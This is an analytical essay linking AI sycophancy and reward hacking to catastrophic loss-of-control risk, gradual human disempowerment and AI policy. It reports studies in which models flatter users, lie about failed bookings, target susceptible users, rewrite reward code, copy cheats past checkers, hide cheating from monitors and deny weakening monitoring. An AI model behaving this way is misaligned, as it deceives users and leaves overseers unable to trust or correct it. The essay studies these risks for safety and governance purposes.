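OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

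The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but the model had learned to win users' approval. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment rather than the result of an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI did not separate the effects of these changes.

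### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced worse behaviour in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they took a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely and repeatedly retrained it on simulated users' reactions. Some of these users asked it to book tickets with a tool that didn't work. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Others said they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and liked being encouraged, so the model learned to encourage them.

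In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the users seeking this kind of support were susceptible. The model learned to identify them from their background details and encouraged only them, giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have had no warning.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they mixed in conventional safety training, which made up as much as three quarters of the data in some runs. This barely reduced the harm to susceptible users, but it improved the model's test scores. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to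 visit New York in such weather.

These users were language models, and real people may be harder to fool. But the paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Batu El and colleagues at Stanford had models compete for the approval of a simulated audience and trained them on the winning texts. IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* reports that sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14%. In the social media version, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models had instructions to stick to the facts.

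### What flattery does to people

There is less evidence about how sycophancy affects people than about how models acquire it. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, but published no measurements of them. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

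The susceptible users in the table also reward an answer that harms them. But the experiments measured what people intended to do after a short exchange, not what happened to their friendships.

### From flattery to cheating, and beyond

The argument linking flattery to loss of control also requires that models that learn to please people start cheating on tasks, and that this cheating leads to misconduct nobody rewarded. Anthropic tested both steps in 2024 by training a model on a series of increasingly complex tasks that it could exploit, beginning with sycophancy. The model sometimes went on to lie deliberately and to rewrite the code that calculated its reward, although the researchers had not trained it to do either. Training it to be harmless didn't stop this. But the researchers had designed the series of tasks carefully, and Williams and colleagues note that the most serious behaviour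 was very rare.

A later experiment, cited in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), produced behaviour closer to the incidents of 2026. Richard Qi and others at Anthropic trained agents on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In simulated tests, the agents then attacked other organisations' systems to get higher rewards.

The misbehaviour may spread because a model rewarded for breaking one rule learns to break rules in general. If so, developers might contain the damage by teaching the model that exploiting a test is compatible with good behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with about 56,000 invented documents. The researchers then trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by printing the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. The documents did not prevent wider misbehaviour.

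### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test, along with instructions not to cheat and to stop and report the problem if it couldn't finish honestly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that an automatic checker had accepted a teammate's cheat.

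Vaid suggests a connection with sycophancy. Companies train models to produce work that evaluators like, which may make the models respond to any sign of approval, from a user or a checker. The experiments partly support this. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the researcher added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68% is still high, and 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. Some may have copied simply because a teammate's code showed them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass.

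Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the checker had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the checker had accepted.

The habit didn't last long. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, so this behaviour isn't inevitable in a capable model. These were all programming tasks, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat.

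### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, thinks the same fault could end in catastrophe. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wiblin (2026) reproduces the lecture in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* and notes that Christiano was not speaking for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he sits on.

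Fakti's *Paul Christiano* outlines his reasoning. Training moves a system towards whatever earns more reward, so it may learn to look for loopholes instead of doing what people intend. Developers penalise the cheating they catch, and some systems respond by hiding it better. Eventually a system may treat the rules and the people who enforce them as obstacles. In Wiblin's summary, the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that they didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take full control.

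Experiments support every step except the last. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised agents whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under heavy training, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. The booking assistant changed in a similar way when it stopped lying and began to discourage travel.

The last step rests mainly on theory. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues that an agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it is confident of succeeding, and that this would require blocking human control. Whether the argument applies to today's models depends on what they have learned. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly, but a model can also cheat out of habit,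 without seeking reward.

Reward hacking by itself is weak evidence that a model would resist correction, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A school pupil who pads her essays because long ones used to get good marks will probably keep doing so when nobody is marking them. Another pupil might pad hers because she cares only about marks. She might also steal the marking scheme, and would have a reason to stop the teacher from changing her grades. The teacher can't tell the two pupils apart from the padding alone.

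Christiano's forecast is also less precise than the headline suggests. He said any number would be a subjective opinion, and the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By "high" he may have meant something like one in seven, or he may have become more worried since September.

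### Testing the link

If a single fault causes both problems, one might expect the most sycophantic models to cheat most. Phan and colleagues tested nine models on ten kinds of task, and measured sycophancy by how far a model moved its forecasts towards a user's stated views or interests. Five models had similar sycophancy scores, between 9 and 12 out of 100, but their overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

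This is evidence against the idea that fixing one problem will fix the other, but it isn't evidence against a shared cause. Companies may have trained their models to flatter less without stopping them from cheating in other ways. Nine models are also too few to settle the question, and a chatbot that gives steady forecasts could still praise a foolish plan.

A stronger objection is that much of the manipulation Gordon fears doesn't require a fault in training. When a company tells a travel assistant to favour a sponsor, or a campaign trains a model to change people's opinions, the model does what its operator wants. Making models more obedient could make such manipulation worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accordingly list manipulation under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The booking assistant's lies would belong with the malfunctions, because nobody asked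 for them.

The argument also covers little else in Gordon's case. Training on ratings helps make creative work more alike, but an employer who replaces a trainee with AI saves money even if the AI is perfectly honest.

### Which remedies carry over

The most promising shared remedy is to judge a model by something it can't easily influence. Vaid recommends that a system accept an agent's code only after the code passes hidden tests. A chatbot company could similarly ask users a month later whether the advice had helped. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good. This rule would make as much sense for agents. These checks work less well when nobody can tell whether the result is good, which will happen more often as AI takes on harder work.

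Developers can also reward honesty directly, but a model can exploit their measure of honesty too. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid a training run after its agents learned to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

Developers could also monitor a model's internal activity during training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment by Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, which it told them not to open. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time. The researchers then used a probe, a small model that recognises patterns of internal activity, to penalise cheating during training. Cheating fell sharply, and in early tests the method could also reduce sycophancy. This is the most direct sign that one method might work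 for both problems. But Goodfire has tried it only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones, and a larger model might learn to cheat without setting off the probe.

Other remedies help with only one of the problems. Making companies disclose sponsorship would reduce manipulation for profit but wouldn't stop an agent from cheating, and isolating test environments would contain an agent without protecting users from flattery. Withdrawing an update worked for GPT-4o because its flattery was obvious within days and OpenAI controlled every copy, but this would help much less against an agent that hid what it was doing. Telling a model to behave is not enough either. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to the instructions often reduced cheating in the tests by Phan and colleagues, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work.

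The two problems may also differ in how much capability a company must give up to fix them. A company can probably make a chatbot less flattering without making it less capable. Cohen's solutions for agents that maximise reward include having them imitate people, avoid actions that might turn out badly, or consider only the near future. All of these seem to reduce what a system can do. Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A company might fix flattery on its own to keep its users' trust, but it would be reluctant to give up capability unless its competitors did the same.

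## Whether gradual harms can add up to a loss of human control

People could also lose control of AI without any fault in how companies train it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which firms, governments and individuals hand over work and decisions because AI handles them better or more cheaply, until people have lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state. This would require neither an AI rebellion nor a planned takeover. If such a future is possible, lost wages, machine-made culture and manipulated opinion might be early stages of a catastrophe, and it would be wrong to assume that the two problems are separate.

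### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with two reasons institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs someone to repeat it. They think this dependence may matter more than votes do, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

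Lost wages weaken people's position first. Someone who earns less has less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what she wants, and she does less damage by going on strike. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 pounds from wages and household spending, and the rest from company profits. If a general strike halves work and spending, the government loses 40 pounds. Now suppose AI takes over most of the work and those proportions reverse. If profits hold up during the same strike, the government loses only 10 pounds.

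Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after people. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens, but give them little say in government. Norway remained democratic after finding oil, probably because it was already a democracy. This suggests that institutions built while a government depends on its people can survive after that dependence ends.

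People could gain income while losing influence. If the economy grew from 100 to 1,000 while people's share of income fell from 60% to 10%, their income would rise from 60 to 100. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI-run businesses used the other 900 to outbid people for land and energy, whose supply had not grown tenfold. People might then struggle to afford necessities in a very wealthy economy.

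Gordon worries that cultural works will become more alike, while Kulveit and colleagues worry more about which ideas survive. A movement that ruined its followers used to lose the people who spread it, but AI could keep spreading the movement's message whatever happened to them. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their text entered later training data, and other companies' models could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

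Manipulation would make it easier to persuade people to hand over more control. It would also reduce a government's need for genuine consent. Automated surveillance and policing would do the same, since even dictators have had to rely on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Each of these changes could speed up the others. AI companies could use their profits to lobby for looser rules, which would then increase their profits. Researchers have measured a similar loop in government surveillance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a finding that facial-recognition firms with government surveillance contracts increased their software production by 48.6%. This gives governments better surveillance tools and a reason to buy more. The finding is good evidence that state demand can strengthen an industry, but it doesn't measure how much influence citizens lost.

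### When a shock becomes unrecoverable

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Companies resist the taxes needed for a basic income. Surveillance has eroded trust in government, and fake videos have made it hard to know what is true. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts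 grow into wars.

A little arithmetic shows how the earlier harms could make the same attack so much worse. Suppose a country can repair 9 units of damage a year. Each unit left over reduces the next year's repairs by half a unit, because people who have lost income or electricity cooperate less. Then

damage left next year = 1.5 × damage left this year − spare capacity

where spare capacity is 9 minus the new damage that occurs every year, and the result can't fall below zero. The table follows an attack that adds 1.5 units. In the first country, ordinary damage is 8 units a year. In the other two, gradual harms have raised it to 8.8. The last column assumes that leftover damage makes people work harder on repairs, so that each unit adds half a unit to capacity.

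| Years after the attack | Spare capacity of 1 | Spare capacity of 0.2 | Spare capacity of 0.2, with people responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.88 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 4.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.97 | 0 |

The first country recovers, but the second gets worse every year, even though the attack was no bigger and the gradual harms raised its ordinary damage by only a tenth. The third recovers fastest, so the outcome depends heavily on how people react.

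In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for describing feedback loops that only make things worse and a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. But resistance may fail, and he thinks that suppressing it could strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early.

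Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because the same connections helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines.

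Her scenario also ends with neither humans nor AI in charge. That would be an existential catastrophe, but not a loss of control in the usual sense. Kulveit's scenario fits that sense better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats it as similar to loss of control, although each system in it may be following its instructions.

### Whether a misled public can agree on rules

A narrower version of the argument depends on public confusion rather than mass unemployment or automated government. Grey and Segerie argue that as AI-made content makes it harder to tell what is true, some people stop trying and collective decisions become dysfunctional. The public might then be unable to agree on rules for dangerous AI. In that case, present-day manipulation would increase the risk of catastrophe even if it had no other lasting effect.

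Tobacco is a partial precedent. Its makers spent decades influencing government policy and public attitudes, and governments eventually restricted it, but late. A delay that long could matter more with AI if a system got out of control in the meantime.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI manipulation makes it harder for the public to agree on safety rules. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg's group and Google DeepMind show that chatbots can change opinions, but they didn't test this. Events in 2026 so far give little support to the idea. Nearly half of Americans wanted a pause in developing advanced AI, politicians from both parties warned of catastrophe, and three states have passed laws on the most powerful models. Distrust of AI companies may even have helped, since people who distrust a company have more reason to want it regulated. The companies had helped to draft the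 chatbot bills that states weakened, and their involvement is a simpler explanation for the weakening than public confusion.

However, agreeing that AI is dangerous is easier than agreeing on a particular rule. Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, while Chris Van Hollen has asked for testing and talks with China. A well-funded campaign could exploit such differences without having to persuade anyone that AI is safe. Researchers could test this by showing people AI-made propaganda and then asking mixed groups to negotiate a rule.

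### Who would keep power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects a few people to end up with extreme power. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people intend is ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He argues that AI systems don't own anything by default, so the 900 in the earlier example would belong to shareholders. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. Honest AI advisers could also warn the leaders of the main countries and AI companies that they were losing control, and these leaders would be few enough to agree to stop.

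In *Also very rough response*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kulveit and a co-author replied that shareholders keep their wealth only as long as the state protects it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody needed her labour. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say over the money. Another participant objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. If that is the better comparison, people at the top would notice and resist, and the process would look more like a conventional AI takeover.

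If inequality became so extreme that a few owners of AI ruled permanently, the result could be an existential catastrophe for everyone else, even with AI that obeyed its owners perfectly. Saeri's experts rated power centralisation among the most likely causes of a catastrophe by 2030. Concentrated power could also make loss of control more or less likely, since fewer people would have to approve a reckless system and fewer would have to agree to stop it.

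Great inequality alone does not amount to a loss of human control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People under a regime that its own soldiers could still overthrow would not meet this condition.

Voters might prevent this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that people will still elect governments, regulate AI and be able to redistribute its profits. Pensioners show that a group can do little paid work and still get its way at elections. But they are a minority in countries that still depend on other people's work.

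Historical evidence offers some support to both sides. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that European governments extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when revolution seemed more likely. If fear of revolt won those rights, automated policing could remove a reason to respect them. But the paper also explains that elites granted rights meant to outlast the threat, instead of one-off concessions, because nobody would have trusted a promise that could lapse as soon as the danger passed.

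It is less certain that displaced workers would vote for redistribution. Economic theories predict that they would, but *What is Work For?* (2026) describes how support for right-wing populists doesn't match that prediction, and examines whether the value people place on work beyond their pay helps explain why. Even successful redistribution would leave most citizens dependent on the government and give it economic leverage over them, whereas a government that depends on their taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative.

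Sceptics can also point out that machines displaced most farm workers in rich countries while democracy spread. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other work, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly everything. This reply depends on a forecast. Reduced hiring of young office workers is consistent with that forecast, but an economy that doesn't need people would be a far larger change.

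### What would count as evidence

The theory is hard to test because it fits both rising and falling living standards. People grow richer under relative disempowerment and poorer under absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture made by humans and the complexity of legislation. Most of these measures record how much AI does, which is different from how much influence people have lost. A company could let AI choose all its suppliers and still be able to take the job back the next day.

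*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests a more specific mechanism. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it, while producing work that reflects human values less well. Researchers could look for this by comparing the two groups' work and how much business each wins.

Attempts to reverse a decision would also test the theory. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, which suggests that people still had control in that case. The theory would gain support if people repeatedly failed to take decisions back from AI because it cost too much or nobody remembered how to do the work. It would also gain support if governments followed voters' wishes less closely as their revenue shifted from wages to AI profits, compared with similar governments whose revenue did not shift. If AI did most of a country's work for years and elections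 still changed its taxes and laws, that would count heavily against the theory.

Such evidence might arrive late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that damage to individual autonomy could accumulate across society "highly speculative", and say methods to detect it are lacking. Davidson would leave most of the work until later, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help solve it. But waiting is safe only if people can still act on what they learn, and according to the theory, they would lose that ability.

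People who accept the theory can still disagree about priorities. Some could conclude that the best way to prevent a later loss of control is to reduce inequality and manipulation now. Kasirzadeh wants research on how social harms combine to get as much attention as research on superintelligence. Others could conclude that AI development should slow down, so that institutions have time to adapt before they stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI may own and decide, but expect competition to undermine those limits unless countries act together.

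The theory also affects the choice between remedies for inequality. A monthly payment from the state would replace lost income but not lost bargaining power. Better education and more job opportunities, which Gordon prefers, would do more to keep people needed, for as long as there is work that AI can't do more cheaply.

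## Which policies serve both concerns and which force a choice

Lawmakers usually write an AI rule to address one harm, but some rules also reduce other harms, and a few conflict with each other. The table lists the main measures and the harms each could reduce if it worked as intended.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In force | Serious manipulation | Little effect |
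| EU code for the most advanced models | Voluntary, in use | Large-scale manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| State laws on companion chatbots | In force in three US states, nine more to follow in 2027 | Manipulation of children | Little effect |
| Copyright settlements and licences | Case by case | Some of creators' lost income | Little effect |
| Retraining funds and lower taxes on labour | Proposed | Lost jobs and income | Gradual loss of human influence |
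| Disclosure duties such as California's SB 53 | In force | Little effect | Misuse and loss of control |
| Independent audits | Part of the EU code; new standards in California | Whatever the auditors check | Whatever the auditors check |
| Liability for harm done by AI | Partly law, partly proposed | Harm with an identifiable victim | Disasters small enough for a company to pay for |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed in Congress | Some future job losses | Loss of control |

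### Rules against manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. An assistant that promotes payday lenders to users with money troubles, as the models in the advertising experiments did, seems to clearly exploit their economic situation. A travel assistant that hides a sponsorship might not be banned, because an overpriced flight may not count as significant harm.

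The Act also imposes duties on the companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only five to fifteen companies would have these duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

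Manipulation therefore goes through the same procedure as loss of control. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model for both, and they should be able to examine a version with as few safeguards as possible. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The code defines manipulation fairly narrowly, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, so a chatbot that flatters one lonely user into a bad decision doesn't obviously fit.

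Companies' own safety frameworks are less consistent. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and explains what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's 2023 framework included persuasion, but the company dropped it in April 2025, saying it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but none for persuasion. All three companies have signed the EU code, which commits them to assess manipulation even if their own frameworks omit it.

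American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, human-like conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the laws typically require operators to disclose that users are talking to AI, protect minors, respond to signs of a crisis and prevent chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Newer laws also regulate how a chatbot talks. From 1 January, New York will prohibit 12 kinds of behaviour towards minors, including "flattery or sycophancy", encouraging secrecy and using what a child said about their health in an earlier session. The law doesn't define flattery, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. A policy analyst quoted by Boston 25 News expects such vagueness to make enforcement harder.

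California's new law is a little more precise. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot, and children who suffer actual harm can sue over some violations. Most of these duties start in July 2027, and the first independent audits are due by 2029.

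The same law bars operators from using personal information from a child's conversation to target advertisements, but allows labelled advertisements related to an interest the child has expressed in the current session. Ji and colleagues mention a stricter proposal, Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

These laws do little for adults, who also take flattering advice and sponsored recommendations. They may also do little about loss of control, because a company can comply by filtering children's conversations without changing how it trains its models. If the company stopped rewarding flattery in training, adults would benefit too, and the company might learn something useful about preventing agents from cheating.

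### Copyright and creative work

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers 1.5 billion dollars for pirating some 480,000 books, or about 3,000 dollars per book before legal fees. The judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which means that American law allows it without permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. The settlement covers only Anthropic's past conduct and gives it no licence for future training.

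Under Alsup's ruling, another developer could avoid a similar settlement by buying the books. At $20 each, 480,000 books would cost less than $10 million, under 1% of the settlement. Other judges don't have to follow his ruling. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested in a case against Meta that training could be unlawful if authors proved that large amounts of AI-written work would damage the market for theirs. The plaintiffs hadn't produced that evidence, and Meta won. Chhabria's argument would do more to protect authors' future income than the settlement does, because it concerns competition from AI rather than how a company obtained its copies.

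Requiring AI developers to buy licences would give creators some continuing income, but it would bring back few commissions. In the earlier example, competition from a £5 AI-made book cover cut an illustrator's price from £300 to £95. If licence fees raised the price of the AI cover to £10, she could charge £100. Thousands of illustrators whose work the developer had used would share the extra £5 from each AI cover.

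Europe gives creators more control over training. Rights holders can opt out of having their work mined for commercial purposes, and the copyright chapter of the EU code commits companies to respect those opt-outs. A novelist who opts out keeps her own books out of the training data, but she still has to compete with a model trained on other writers' work.

None of these measures directly protects variety. Licensing could even reduce it, since a developer can negotiate more cheaply with one large publisher than with a thousand small ones, and so might train on a narrower range of books. But fees might also keep some unusual writers in work. Copyright was never designed to reward a book for being unlike other books, so a government that wanted more variety might do better to fund it through arts grants and prizes. Copyright has almost no bearing on catastrophe, except that better records of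 training data could help researchers find dangerous material in it.

### Tax, training and wages

Gordon would rather reduce wage inequality and improve education than regulate AI. Such measures are rare in American federal documents about AI. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 enacted and proposed documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows how many documents mentioned each risk and how many gave specific measures against it.

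| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

Federal policymakers paid far more attention to manipulation than to AI that pursues its own goals, which got only slightly more attention than inequality. But the collection leaves out most laws that apply to everyone, such as income tax and the minimum wage. These are the laws Gordon would use, so the figures probably understate what the government does about inequality.

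Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals in Congress for workers. Senator Mark Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. He and the Republican Mike Rounds also support a commission to work out how Congress should help workers as AI changes the job market.

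Grants large enough to restore entry-level jobs could be expensive. In the earlier example, AI raised the net cost of training a beginner by £24,000 a year, and a government would have to pay that much per trainee to undo the change. Retraining costs less per person, but it helps only if it leads to work that AI won't soon take over. Raising the minimum wage would help people who keep their jobs but also give employers another reason to automate.

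Taxes can encourage automation even where it wastes money. Suppose an employee wants to take home 75 dollars for a piece of work that software could do for 90. If tax makes up 25% of what the employer pays for labour and 5% of what it pays for software, the employee costs 100 dollars and the software about 95. The firm automates, although the software is more expensive before tax. If tax made up 15% of both prices, the employee would cost about 88 dollars and the software about 106. The 25% and 5% rates are close to what Acemoglu and two co-authors estimated for the United States in 2020, and he wants governments to equalise them. That would save jobs where the costs are close, but not where software could do the same work for 20 dollars.

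Measures that keep people in paid work could also slow gradual disempowerment, but they would do nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer system.

### Rules for the most powerful models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This is a much lower threshold than the million deaths used by the Delphi study. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. They must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*.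 The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

SB 53 works mainly through publicity. It doesn't set a required level of safety, but the state can fine a company that breaks its own published commitments. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report break-ins like those of 2026, in which nobody was hurt. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That might include OpenAI's agent, which weakened monitoring and then denied having done so.

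In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The state is already considering stronger rules. In *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, Varona (2026) reports that on 18 November California recommended legislation on security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency responses.

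The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than SB 53. Under the version described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need an annual audit, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety continuously. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company, initially for up to 45 days.

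Neither measure addresses slow harms. The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, counts only damage done in a single incident, so it would not count a thousand firms each hiring ten fewer graduates, or the gradual loss of human influence. The computing threshold also exempts some models that are good at manipulation, such as the small, freely available one that researchers tuned in the persuasion experiments.

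Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency was in place. Crowell & Moring report that its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Current models have already done the first two. If Congress required a system to meet every criterion, developers could release some very dangerous models that lacked one. If any criterion were enough, the ban would cover models that people use every day.

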